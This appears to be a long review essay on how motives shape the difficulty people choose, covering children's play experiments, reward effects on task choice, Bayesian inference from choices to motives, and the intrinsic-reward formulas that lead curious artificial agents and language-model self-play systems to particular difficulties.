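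The experiment measured effort more than difficulty, though. Every child got the pencil or the stickers, so walking the spiral took time and energy but carried little risk of failure. We can't infer from it that the same children would accept a real chance of losing.

In two further experiments, children searched for something. In one task, a ball was either in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other side. In the other task, children looked for a button that played music, on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Children first searched for a practical reason, such as needing the ball for a ramp toy, and then chose where to play hide-and-seek with the materials from the other task.

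In the original experiment, 9 of 40 four- and five-year-olds started with the larger space when they had a practical reason to search, and 24 of 40 did when they were playing. In the replication, the numbers were 10 of 40 and 30 of 40. Random choice would give about 20 of 40, so the original result doesn't clearly show that children playing for fun wanted a harder search (*p* = .27), but the replication does (*p* = .002).

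Of the 54 children who chose the larger space for play, 36 pointed to the smaller one when asked which side would be easier if they "really wanted" to find the target. This is good evidence that most of them didn't choose the harder search by mistake. But the practical search always came first, so the children may have chosen differently the second time because they had already had an easy search. Hide-and-seek with one drawer is also barely a game, so a child who picks twelve drawers may only want more than one place to look, rather than a harder search.

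Three-year-olds also preferred the larger space, even when the search had a practical purpose. Of 29 children, 17 chose it for the practical search and 22 for play. Only 12 correctly named the smaller side as easier. They may not have understood that more places to look means a longer search, or the bigger toy may have been too tempting. Chu and Schulz also suggest that younger children may care less about efficiency, or more about play, and so treat even a practical job as a game. Any of these would produce the same choice, so a three-year-old choosing the harder search is very weak evidence about motive.

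In the replication, each extra month of age made a child about 7 per cent less likely to choose the larger space for a practical search, but age made no difference to the choice for play. Children at this stage seem to be developing the ability, or the willingness, to take the easy way when there is a reason to. Goddu and colleagues found no reliable link, over the wider age range in their bowling pilot, between age and the difference between children's choices for fun and for winning (*r* = 0.21, *p* = .20). But with 37 children a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so the pilot could easily have missed a moderate one.

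### What were the children after?

Chu, Rule and colleagues leave open what children want when they play for fun. Children may enjoy the difficulty itself, or something that comes with it. If they play partly to find out what they can do, as the pilot suggested, they should prefer levels where they don't already know whether they will succeed. They would then avoid both the easiest level and any level they were sure to fail.

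Chu and Schulz suggest that children may enjoy choosing how much effort to make, rather than high effort itself. They point out that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. When asked what makes an activity playful, children often mention being free to choose. Chu and Schulz's tasks couldn't separate the two ideas, because fetching a pencil from a cup is so easy that the only way to change the task is to make it harder. Beach Bowling could separate them, at least in Experiment 2, where children could move either up or down from medium difficulty. If children had only wanted to make the game their own, they would have had no obvious reason to go up more than down. They should also have changed the win-irrelevant settings more when playing for fun, but they generally didn't.

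Another suggestion is that children at play invent rewards as well as difficulties. Chu and Schulz predict that children would run faster for thirty made-up points than for a part that makes a toy work, and would rather put pencils away in a box with no bottom than in an ordinary one. These are thought experiments so far. If the predictions are right, difficulty is only one of several things that children adjust when they play, and a test that offers only easy and hard settings will miss the rest. On this view, play is valuable because made-up problems lead people to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have, even if the child learns nothing about the task.

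Wanting to improve can also look like wanting a challenge. In *Children Spontaneously Design Curricula to Tackle Challenging Tasks*, Dahmani, Yiu and Gopnik (2025) gave 5- to 7-year-olds video games and offered a sticker for winning Level 3, which they had made too hard for the children to win at first. After failing it, 16 of 22 children in the first experiment dropped to an easier level. Children who did well on a level then tended to move up, and those who did badly tended to stay or move down. Someone who saw only a child's move from Level 1 to Level 3 might think the child loved a challenge, even though winning Level 3 was the only way to get the sticker.

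Some children could also choose Level 4, which was harder still and earned no sticker. In the second experiment, children picked it only 3.66 per cent of the time. This suggests they had little interest in more difficulty than the prize required, at least while a prize was on offer and they had at most ten rounds to win it. Dahmani and colleagues didn't run a version without stickers, so we don't know whether the same children would have tried Level 4 for fun.

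Playing the easier levels was also not a very efficient way to get the sticker. In the second experiment, 78.6 per cent of the children who chose their own levels eventually won Level 3, compared with 94.4 per cent of those who had to keep practising it. The children's choices are compatible with both a mistaken idea of how to practise and Dahmani and colleagues' suggestion that completing a level was satisfying in itself.

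### From the choice back to the motive

In *Fun Isn't Easy*, the experimenters told children to play for fun or to win, then observed what they chose. A test of motive has to start with an agent's choice and infer a motive that nobody assigned. This reverse inference can fail even when the experiment has worked perfectly.

Children themselves infer from inefficient behavior that someone is playing. Chu and Schulz showed 24 children, mostly of preschool age, three short stories in which two characters did the same job, one efficiently and one not. In one story, a character picked up sticks from the ground for a campfire while another jumped for sticks on a tree. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient character in all three stories, and another 9 did so in two.

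But the experimenter had told the children that one character was playing and the other was doing what they were supposed to do, so the children only had to match two motives to two characters. Chu and Schulz note that, given other options, the children might just as readily have called the inefficient character naughty or silly. Outside the experiment, people also act inefficiently because they are following a ritual or a safety procedure, or because the movement itself is the goal, as in dancing.

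We can estimate how well an observer could tell from a child's Beach Bowling score whether the child was playing for fun or to win. In Experiment 2, the group averages differed by *d* = 1.67, or 1.67 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, and the groups are the same size, the best simple rule is to guess "for fun" for scores above the midpoint between the averages, about 1.92, and "to win" for scores below it. Since scores go up in steps of 0.25, this means guessing "for fun" for any score of 2 or more.

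Each average is 0.835 spreads from the line, which is half of 1.67. In a normal curve, about 80 per cent of cases lie on the correct side of a line that far from the average. So the observer would classify about 80 per cent of the children correctly, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin.

That figure is rough, because it rests on 44 children. If they were split evenly, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.4, which would put the observer's success between 69 and 88 per cent. The figure also measures how well an observer can tell from a score which instruction a child has just heard. In Experiment 1 the same children set up both games, so a child could start and stop "playing for fun" within one session. A lasting preference might be harder to detect, since nobody would have told the child to act on it.

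The 80 per cent also depends on the two motives being equally common. Suppose instead that only one child in ten is playing for fun. Among 1,000 children, 100 are playing for fun and 900 to win. The rule correctly picks out 80 of the 100, but it also picks out 180 of the 900 by mistake. The chance that a child with a hard score is playing for fun is therefore

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 80/260 ≈ 0.31.

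This calculation uses Bayes's theorem, which combines how well a choice fits each motive with the prior, or how common each motive was beforehand. The hard score is evidence that the child is playing for fun, because it raises the chance from 10 to 31 per cent, but the child is still more likely to be playing to win. An observer who reads the score as 80 per cent certainty commits the base-rate fallacy, which *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* describes as a reverse inference that ignores the prior.

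When 900 of 1,000 children are playing to win, an observer who uses the halfway line makes 200 mistakes, while one who ignores the scores and always guesses "to win" makes 100. Under the same assumptions, the line that leads to the fewest mistakes is much higher. An observer who uses it correctly identifies about 32 of the 100 children playing for fun and mislabels about 14 of the other 900, making a little over 80 mistakes in all. About seven in ten children who score above that line are playing for fun, but the observer misses about two-thirds of the children who are.

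If a third group of children is indifferent and chooses all four levels at random, 62 per cent of them will score 2 or more, and an observer using the halfway line will wrongly count those children as playing for fun. Moving the line doesn't solve this, because one line can only sort children into two groups. The observer would need several choices from each child, or to know from another source how many children are indifferent.

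## Do rewards push people towards easier tasks?

A reward for success usually pushes people towards easier tasks if it is the same at every difficulty. Few experiments have measured this directly, and the two best known date from the 1970s. Paying people just to take part gives them no reason to change the difficulty, and asking them to learn can lead them to choose harder tasks.

### Paying people to succeed

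In *Expectancy determinants of intrinsically motivated behavior*, Shapira (1976) gave 60 undergraduates a choice of seven tasks of varying difficulty. Each student picked the one they would most like to work on and ranked the other six. Shapira offered some of them $2.50 for completing the task and offered the others no money. The students who could earn money chose fairly easy tasks, though not the easiest, while the others chose rather difficult ones.

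Students got the $2.50 only if they succeeded, and the amount was the same at every difficulty, so the difference is in the direction that the ring-toss model predicts. To explain the unpaid choices, Shapira supposed that the satisfaction of success rises faster and faster as tasks get harder. In Atkinson's model it rises at a steady rate, which makes an even chance of success the best choice. If satisfaction grows with the square of difficulty, its average value is *d*²(1 − *d*), which peaks at a difficulty of two thirds. That fits the unpaid students, who chose rather difficult tasks.

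This model fits the paid students less well. With a prize worth *V*, the total becomes (1 − *d*)(*V* + *d*²). As *V* rises from 0 to 1/4, the best difficulty falls from two thirds to one half. Above 1/4 it drops straight to 0, because no harder task is then worth as much as a certain prize. So nobody should choose a task that is fairly easy but not the easiest, yet the paid students did. The ring-toss model has the opposite problem. In that model, a prize can move people gradually towards easy tasks, but unpaid people never choose a difficulty above 0.5. Squaring is only one way for satisfaction to accelerate. The paid students may also have felt sure of completing several of the easier tasks, in which case they gave up nothing by skipping the easiest.

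Grades seem to have a similar effect on children. In 1978 the psychologist Susan Harter had sixth-graders choose anagrams to solve, either as a game or for letter grades, and the children working for grades chose easier ones. Butler and Nisan (1986) cite Harter's finding that expecting a grade affected children's motivation much as other extrinsic rewards do. A grade depends on how well a child does, so it is a reward for success. But some of the children may have chosen easy anagrams to avoid a bad grade, which can feel like a punishment.

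*Control of Level of Challenge and Its Effect on Task Persistence* (Kidd, 1985) reports that children enjoyed Harter's three- to six-letter anagrams more as the difficulty rose from very easy to hard. Their enjoyment fell sharply for anagrams they found very difficult, even when they solved them. This is hard to reconcile with Atkinson's and Shapira's assumption that success is most satisfying when the task is hardest. Perhaps the long struggle spoiled the pleasure of finding the answer.

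At least one later study didn't find that aiming for a result makes children choose easier tasks. In *The Effect of Level of Task Difficulty on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, fifth- and sixth-graders used an educational computer program twice, three weeks apart. One group's instructions stressed reaching a set goal, another's stressed solving problems and learning, and a control group received neither kind. The children aiming for the goal didn't choose easier levels than the others. All three groups moved to harder levels, both during the session and in a period of free time without rewards.

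Familiarity may explain some of this, because children become less likely to fail at each level as they get better at a program. A child who moves up may therefore face the same chance of failure as before. The dissertation also criticises earlier research for making the reward depend on the product of the activity. If the dissertation's own rewards depended less on the result, the model wouldn't predict much of a shift.

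A prize for success probably lowers the difficulty people choose. Shapira and Harter found this effect in different age groups with different rewards, and children setting up Beach Bowling games to win also made them easier. But Shapira's sample was small, and it is much less certain that the effect lasts once people know a task well.

### Paying people to take part

Suppose every child who plays ring-toss gets a sticker, whether or not her ring lands on the peg. If the sticker is worth *W* to her, her total becomes *W* + *U*(*d*). She gets *W* wherever she stands, so her best spot doesn't change.

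A reward of this kind might still have an indirect effect. Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on whether rewards reduce people's interest in a task. On average, people who expect a tangible reward are less likely to return to the task in their free time, and rewards for taking part have at least as large an effect as rewards for doing well. Most of these experiments didn't measure difficulty, but the model suggests that people might choose easier tasks. If a reward halves the value of the activity, *A*, from 1 to 0.5, a child with an effort cost of 1 and nothing to win should move from a difficulty of 0.375 to 0.25.

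A child who still loves throwing but wants a sticker worth 1 makes the same move. An experimenter could distinguish the two by taking the reward away. The child who wanted the sticker should go back to 0.375, while the child who has lost interest should stay at 0.25. The Purdue dissertation found no sign of lasting damage to children's interest, since they went on choosing harder levels when there was nothing to win.

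### Asking people to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on free choice among tasks. It analysed the choices of 382 adults, who each earned $1 for finishing, however well they did. On each turn, participants chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a member of that family liked, and found out whether they were right.

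In the easiest family the monsters differed in only one feature, which determined what they ate. The second family had an extra feature that made no difference, and in the third the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. Participants first made 15 compulsory guesses for each family, then 250 guesses for whichever families they liked. Ten and colleagues told about half of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test at the end, and gave the others no goal.

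| Family | Share of free guesses, no goal | Share of free guesses, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Second easiest | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hardest that people could learn | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People without a goal leaned slightly towards the easiest family and otherwise divided their guesses almost evenly. On average they showed little preference for challenge, but individuals differed widely. Of these 186 people, 52 mastered all three learnable families anyway, and those 52 favoured the two hardest families, much like the people preparing for the test.

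The instruction to learn moved people towards harder tasks, whereas Shapira's $2.50 reward moved them towards easier ones. This is because the test covered all four task families, so it made little sense to keep practising one that was already easy. Someone who cared only about the test would therefore choose hard families, and an observer who didn't know about the test could mistake this for a love of difficulty.

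Ten and colleagues also tried to work out what guided each person's choices. They gave every family two scores. *PC* was the share of the person's last 15 guesses that were correct, and *LP*, for learning progress, was the change in that share between the earlier and later guesses. The value of a family was then

*U* = *w*PC × *PC* + *w*LP × *LP*,

where the two weights differed from person to person, and a higher value made the person more likely to choose that family. For more than 70 per cent of people in each group, this model predicted choices better than one that used only *PC* or only *LP*.

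On average, people without a goal preferred families they got right (*w*PC = 0.255 after scaling), while people preparing for the test avoided them (−0.232). The average weights on learning progress were close to zero in both groups, at 0.079 and 0.062, but individual weights were spread widely on either side. So learning progress seems to have influenced many people's choices, but that doesn't mean most of them were seeking it.

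Ten and colleagues compared people who mainly followed learning progress with people who mainly chose task families they often got wrong. In the first group, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent in the second. The second group spent more of their time on the random family, where practice couldn't reduce their failure rate.

### When there is nothing to win

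Kidd's own experiment closely resembled the ring-toss example. Kidd gave 81 four-year-olds a bean bag to throw through a hole in a board, with no prize, and let them stop whenever they liked. In one session, each child could stand at any of six lines. In the other, Kidd assigned the child to the nearest line, 79 centimetres from the board, or the farthest, about three metres away.

| Where the child stood | Average throws | Average hits | Hits as a share of throws |
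|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest line | 18.1 | 8.7 | 48% |
| Wherever the child liked | 21.7 | 7.2 | 33% |
| Farthest line | 11.8 | 0.2 | 2% |

When they could choose where to stand, the children hit about 33 per cent of their throws, although they could have hit nearly half by staying at the nearest line. They clearly weren't trying to hit as often as possible. But they may not have been looking for a challenge either, because choosing lines at random would also have lowered their success rate. If accuracy fell steadily from the nearest line to the farthest, children who chose at random would have hit about 25 per cent of the time. The higher actual rate suggests that the children stood somewhat closer, on average, than they would have by choosing at random.

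The children also gave up soonest when they had to throw from the farthest line. In the session where they could choose, they made slightly more throws than children at the nearest line, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Near-hopeless tasks seem to put children off much more reliably than moderate ones attract them.

Adults who set their own goals don't simply look for a certain failure rate either. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) had 175 people play an alchemist learning to make potions. On each of 144 turns, players chose which of six potions to attempt, then picked two or four ingredients in order. They earned nothing for succeeding.

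A potion needing two of the four available ingredients had 12 possible recipes. A player who has tried six of them without success has made no visible progress but has ruled out half the recipes. If the rest are equally likely, the chance of success on the next attempt has doubled from 1 in 12 to 1 in 6. Molinaro and colleagues call this "latent learning progress", and it explained people's choices of potion better than visible progress did. People differed in how they used it, depending partly on whether they noticed that some recipes could be built from others.

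This makes difficulty hard to judge from someone's record. An observer who sees a player fail six times and try again might conclude that the player enjoys failing, even though the player has good reason to think success is getting closer.

### Do people enjoy medium difficulty most?

There is much more evidence on enjoyment, and it mostly favours medium difficulty. Brändle and colleagues analysed ratings of player-made levels in three video games. In the puzzle game *Robozzle*, with 376,341 votes on 7,994 levels, players liked levels of medium difficulty best. But players also provided the difficulty ratings, and they may have called a level "medium" because they enjoyed it.

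The racing game *Trackmania* avoids that problem because level creators set the difficulty. But Brändle and colleagues measured enjoyment by counting the awards players gave each level, and a level that more people play has more chances to receive awards.

The best data come from *Super Mario Maker*, with 115,032 levels and more than 32 million attempts. Brändle and colleagues measured difficulty as the proportion of players who tried a level but never finished it, and enjoyment as the proportion who gave it a star. Players again liked medium levels, but they also liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones. They may have enjoyed winning as well as being challenged, or liked levels that were as easy as they expected.

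Brändle and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people got the same pay whether or not they played. In the first, 98 people guessed numbers produced by machines that varied in predictability. They stayed longest with the second most predictable of the five kinds, which only just counts as medium predictability. In the second, 44 people uncovered hidden numbers on grids, and they stayed longer when the numbers were higher, although the points were worth nothing.

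Even an unpaid task can offer a small prize, such as worthless points or the chance to look clever. In *Challenge seeking*, Jagacinski, Kumar and Kokkinou (2008) let people choose the difficulty of ten problems. After neutral instructions, people first preferred a moderate level, but the pattern was different after instructions that tied their self-esteem to the result.

Brändle and colleagues also suggest why Cutting and colleagues found that a balanced opponent made no difference to enjoyment. People may enjoy medium difficulty because it lets them make progress, and an opponent that keeps adjusting to the player may prevent that. The activity may matter too. *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities* reports that online chess players enjoyed games against stronger opponents more than games against weaker ones, but that research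 on other activities hasn't consistently supported the idea of an ideal challenge. Medium difficulty is therefore a reasonable first guess for games but a poor one for tasks in general.

### People also avoid hard work

People often choose the easier of two tasks when both lead to the same result, and they expect others to do so. Bennett-Pierre, Asaba and Gweon (2018), in *Preschoolers consider expected task difficulty to decide what to do*, told people that the puppet Cookie Monster was hungry and wanted a cookie as fast as possible. He could open one door by building a tower of 6 blocks or another by building a tower of 15. Of 95 adults, 6.3 per cent said he should build the larger tower, compared with 34.4 per cent of 90 children aged 3 to 5 who knew which tower was harder.

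When Bennett-Pierre and colleagues included the children who didn't know which tower was harder, 57.3 per cent of 110 chose the easier one, a result that guessing could easily produce. The task is also weak evidence of what people enjoy, because participants chose for a puppet rather than themselves. They were told the puppet was in a hurry, which made him outcome-seeking. The larger tower meant more work, but not necessarily a greater risk of failure.

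Children may also take some time to start avoiding mental work in their own choices. *Developmental changes in children's training strategies* (Serko, Leonard and Ruggeri, 2022) describes a 2019 experiment by Niebaum and colleagues in which people chose between two games to play, with no test to prepare for. Adults and 11-year-olds preferred the less demanding game, but 6-year-olds didn't.

The best-known evidence in adults comes from six experiments by Kool and colleagues (2010), which generally found that people preferred the less demanding of two options. Randez and Hélie object in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors* (2024) that those experiments didn't adjust the options to each person's ability, so someone who avoided the harder option may have disliked effort or may just have been bad at the task.

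To separate these explanations, Randez and Hélie tailored an easy and a hard version of each task to each student's performance. In three experiments with different students, each student then chose between the two versions 18 times. Randez and Hélie classed students who chose the hard version at most 4 times as avoiding it, and those who chose it at least 14 times as seeking it.

| Task | Accuracy, easy and hard | Avoided the hard version | No clear preference | Sought the hard version |
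|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the lengths of two lines | 94% and 84% | 9 | 26 | 3 |
| Pressing a key when a moving square reached its target | 80% and 57% | 2 | 30 | 6 |
| Repeating a sequence from memory | 91% and 66% | 14 | 17 | 9 |

If every student chose at random, fewer than one per experiment would fall into each of the outer groups. So some students really did avoid the hard version and others sought it, even though the tasks were equally hard for everyone as measured by accuracy. Preferences were clearest in the memory task, where all 40 students rated the hard version as more effortful. In the other two tasks, several students couldn't tell which version took more effort, or thought it was the easy one.

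In each experiment, students who did better at the hard version still chose it slightly more often, with correlations of 0.195, 0.265 and 0.282. None was statistically significant on its own, but combining them gives a correlation of about 0.25 across 116 students, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The results are also a problem for the simplest version of the activity curve. In all three tasks, the chance of success was closer to even on the hard version, so anyone playing purely for that kind of challenge should have chosen it nearly every time. Only 18 of the 116 students did. The points for correct answers may have drawn some people to the easy version, but the more likely explanation is that few people enjoy comparing the lengths of lines.

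### How the same person can do both

In the ring-toss model, the same person can seek challenge and avoid effort. When there is no prize, the best difficulty is 1/2 − *k*/(8*A*), where *k* is how tiring the person finds the activity and *A* is how much they value it. This falls to zero once *k* reaches four times *A*. A chess player with *k* = 1 and *A* = 1 should choose a difficulty of 0.375. If they find a memory test just as tiring but value it at only 0.2, they should choose the easiest version, because *k* is then more than four times *A*.

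Much of the disagreement between the two sets of experiments comes from people's reasons for doing the task. Video-game players have already decided that the game is worth their time, while students in a laboratory are often doing a dull task for course credit. Someone may avoid hard memory problems in the laboratory but look for stronger opponents at chess, so we would learn little about their attitude to chess from watching them in the laboratory.

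The model doesn't account for learning. Someone who finds a task effortful and boring may still choose the hard version to get better at it, and will probably choose an easier one after mastering it or giving up. This may be why many people in Ten and colleagues' experiment moved between families instead of settling on one.

### How large a shift should we expect?

We know how often the children succeeded at each of Bayless and Schlottmann's marble games, so we can roughly estimate how much a reward changed the difficulty they chose. When the children could win a sticker, the number choosing the easiest game rose from 21 to 26 of the 32. Based on the success rates, the average difficulty they chose fell by between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on how many of the 11 who first chose a harder game had picked the hardest one.

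That is smaller than the 0.125 drop the model predicts for a sticker worth as much as the best possible game. But about two thirds of the children had started with the easiest game and couldn't move any lower, and experience may have caused part of the change. In the first Beach Bowling experiment, the average setting fell by about a fifth of the range of levels. Shifts of this size are detectable in a group but easy to miss in one person who chooses only once or twice.

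A large average shift also doesn't show that a group contains many people who love a challenge. Suppose that, among the 116 students in Randez and Hélie's experiments, those who sought the hard version chose it 16 times in 18, those without a clear preference 9 times, and those who avoided it twice. Together they would choose it 995 times, and 657 of those choices would come from students without a clear preference. If a large prize then led everyone to choose the easy version every time, those students would account for about two thirds of the shift.

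In the ring-toss model, the people who value an activity most also move least towards easier tasks when offered a given prize. A better sign that someone is process-seeking is that they keep choosing the hard version over many unpaid rounds and give it up only slowly as the prize for success grows.

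## How do artificial agents with built-in curiosity choose difficulty?

Artificial agents with built-in curiosity may choose the easiest task, one of medium difficulty or pure noise, depending on their reward formula. Because the designer wrote that formula, we can work out which difficulty each reward should lead an agent to choose, and when two different rewards should lead to the same choice. We can't do this with ordinary chatbots, and Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that the goals chatbots choose when left to themselves differ from people's.

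### What designers reward

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, a follow-up to their 2007 typology of intrinsic rewards, Oudeyer and Kaplan count a reward as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. By this definition, a robot that looks for surprises of any kind is intrinsically motivated, but one that looks for a charger when its battery runs low isn't, even though the low-battery signal comes from inside the robot.

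Two classes of intrinsic reward are relevant to difficulty. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent predicted with what happened, while competence-based rewards compare a goal the agent set itself with what it achieved. Researchers call agents with competence-based rewards autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines them as agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.

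Suppose a robot has three boxes, each with four buttons and a lamp that can light up in four colours. On every turn it chooses a box, names a colour and presses the button it expects to produce that colour. It succeeds if the lamp shows the colour it named.

- In the mastered box, the robot knows what every button does, but the buttons stick one time in twenty and light a wrong colour. Its success rate is steady at 0.95.
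- In the improving box, the buttons never stick, but their effect depends on a row of switches, and the robot is still learning the rule. Its success rate has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.
- In the noise box, the lamp lights up at random whatever the robot presses. Its success rate stays at 0.25.

The table shows how much each box is worth under five rewards, with all constants set to 1.

| Reward | Mastered box | Improving box | Noise box | Box chosen |
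|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Noise |
| Familiarity | 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 | Mastered |
| Intermediate success | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Improving |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | Improving |
| Empowerment (in bits) | 1.63 | 0.40 | 0 | Mastered |

The **prediction-error** reward is *r* = *C* × *E*, where *E* is the gap between what the agent predicted and what it observed, and *C* is a constant. If a wrong colour counts as an error of 1, the average error is the robot's failure rate, so harder boxes give more reward. The robot chooses the noise box and never leaves. Practice would lower its errors, and therefore its reward, on the improving box but not on the noise box. Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe a competence-based version, which rewards the agent for choosing the goals it is worst at and also leads the robot to the noise box.

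**Familiarity.** Inverting the formula to *r* = *C*/*E* gives a robot that prefers whatever it predicts best. Oudeyer and Kaplan think it reasonable to call this reward intrinsic too, although it won't usually make an agent explore. An agent can therefore choose the easiest task for an intrinsic reward rather than for a prize.

**Intermediate success.** The designer picks a target level of error, *E*σ, and the reward falls off on either side of it:

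*r* = *C*₁ × exp(−*C*₂(*E* − *E*σ)²).

Oudeyer and Kaplan object that this leaves the target to the engineer's intuition, and that one target may not suit every situation. The table uses a simpler formula with the same peak, 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|, where *p* is the success rate. This formula favours the improving box, but only because the lamp has four colours. With two colours, random guessing would succeed half the time, and the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 from the noise box.

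**Learning progress.** Here the reward is the fall in average error between an earlier period and now:

*r* = ⟨*E*(*t* − θ)⟩ − ⟨*E*(*t*)⟩.

Only the improving box gives the robot any reward, and the reward stops once the robot has mastered that box. But the robot must compare its errors within a single task. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to stare at a white wall. Its errors drop sharply, but it has learned nothing. Similarly, if a robot moved from the noise box to the mastered box, its error would fall from 0.75 to 0.05, which looks like more progress than the improving box offers.

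**Empowerment.** This reward measures how much control an agent's actions have over what it will sense. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and a later observation:

*r* = max *I*(*A*ₜ, …, *A*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ),

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. Four buttons that always produced their own colours would be worth 2 bits. Sticking reduces this to 1.63 in the mastered box, and the noise box is worth nothing because the buttons have no effect. The improving box is really worth the full 2 bits, but a robot that understands it well enough to be right 60 per cent of the time would estimate only about 0.40. It would therefore choose the box it had already mastered, and might never find out that the other one gives it more control.

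### Why learning progress often leads to medium difficulty

Whether a learning-progress agent chooses medium difficulty depends on how it learns, because the formula for learning progress contains no preference for it. Suppose the agent's success rate, *p*, follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears mastery. In the standard version of that curve, the gain from one more try is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. The activity curve in the ring-toss model has the same shape, so a learning-progress agent would stand in the same place as a child who simply enjoys an uncertain throw.

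If each try instead closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's success rate *p* and 1, the gain is 0.1 × (1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at a success rate of 0.1 but only 0.01 at 0.9. With the same reward, the agent now chooses the hardest task it can learn. Ten and colleagues make a related point about students, whose best use of study time depends heavily on the shape of a learning curve they can't see in advance.

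Random variation can also look like progress. Many designers use the absolute value of the change in success rate, so that the agent returns to skills it is losing as well as those it is gaining. If the robot compares its last 15 tries at the noise box with the 15 before, the two success rates will differ by about 0.13 on average by chance, which isn't far below the 0.20 difference at the improving box. With 100 tries in each period, the average difference falls to about 0.05, but the robot takes longer to notice real improvement.

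### Programs that set their own curriculum

Designers use these ideas more to train programs faster than to study motives, since an agent that practises at the right difficulty wastes less time. In a 2018 method by Carlos Florensa and colleagues, the program keeps goals that it reaches neither too rarely nor too often and trains a generator to produce more like them. The method thus rewards intermediate success, accepting a range of success rates instead of a single target rate.

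In asymmetric self-play, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced at about the same time, two copies of an agent, called Alice and Bob, take turns. Alice does something, and Bob has to undo or repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step he takes, and Alice gets more reward the longer Bob takes compared with her. She does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for him, so the method needs no difficulty band. Every task is possible, because Alice has just shown that it can be done or reversed. As Bob improves, the old tasks stop bringing Alice reward.

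Learning progress is harder to use because the agent has to estimate it for every goal, including goals it has hardly tried. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a small language model make these estimates in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. Growing a lion takes several steps and is impossible if, for example, there is no water for the plants. Of 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible and 16 per cent involved only grasping an object. Only about 25 (0.1 per cent) involved growing a carnivore.

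What the agent ought to know is how much it will improve at a goal *g* by practising it. Since it can't measure the future, it uses the recent past. A second copy of the language model reads the goal and estimates the current chance of success, *C*ₜ(*g*), and the system compares this with the estimate from an older saved version:

*ALP*(*g*) = |*C*ₜ(*g*) − *C*ₜ₋ₙ(*g*)|.

The agent picks goals in proportion to their absolute learning progress (*ALP*), except for a share of random picks that falls from 100% to 20%. Because the language model treats similar sentences similarly, success at growing one plant also raises its estimates for other plants.

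After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in all four categories of possible goals. No other method did this unless experts had sorted the goals into groups beforehand. With expert groups, a simpler method learned faster because it could drop all the impossible goals at once. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalising from a small model in a controlled game. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so an impossible goal fails every time and shows no progress. The experiment is good evidence that the method avoids impossible goals, but not that it would avoid a noise box.

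In one later test, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else. Every goal then had an absolute learning progress (*ALP*) of zero, so the formula did not favor any goal over another. An observer at that point would see a curious agent choosing much as an indifferent one does.

### Language models that write their own exercises

Since 2025, researchers have built versions of this for large language models, in which a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and the proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The usual reason to aim for medium difficulty is how the solver is trained. Many of these systems compare each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If four answers out of eight are right, the right ones score 0.5 above the average and the wrong ones 0.5 below it. If all eight are right,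 or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play both roles with short computer programs. In the simplest tasks, the solver sees a program with its input and must work out the output, or sees the output and must find an input that gives it. If *p* is the solver's success rate, the proposer earns

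*r* = 1 − *p*, or 0 if *p* is 0 or 1.

This reward is highest when the solver almost always fails but succeeds at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours "tasks of moderate difficulty". They also describe it as measuring how much the model will improve, but it depends only on how often the solver fails. It is the same as Oudeyer and Kaplan's reward for incompetence, except that it is zero for impossible problems.

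Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used mathematics questions and separate models for the two roles. With no program to check the answers, they took the solver's most common answer to each question as correct. Their proposer earns

*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|,

where *p* is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, had the proposer write questions from documents that the solver couldn't see, so that the documents supplied the correct answers. Their reward is

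*r* = exp(−(*v* − 0.25)²/0.02),

where *v* is the variance of the solver's right-or-wrong marks, equal to *p*(1 − *p*). A valid question the solver never gets right still earns about 0.04, while an invalid one costs 0.1.

If the solver makes eight attempts and the most common answer is the correct one, the rewards compare as follows:

| Right answers out of 8 | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* | *SPICE* |
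|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
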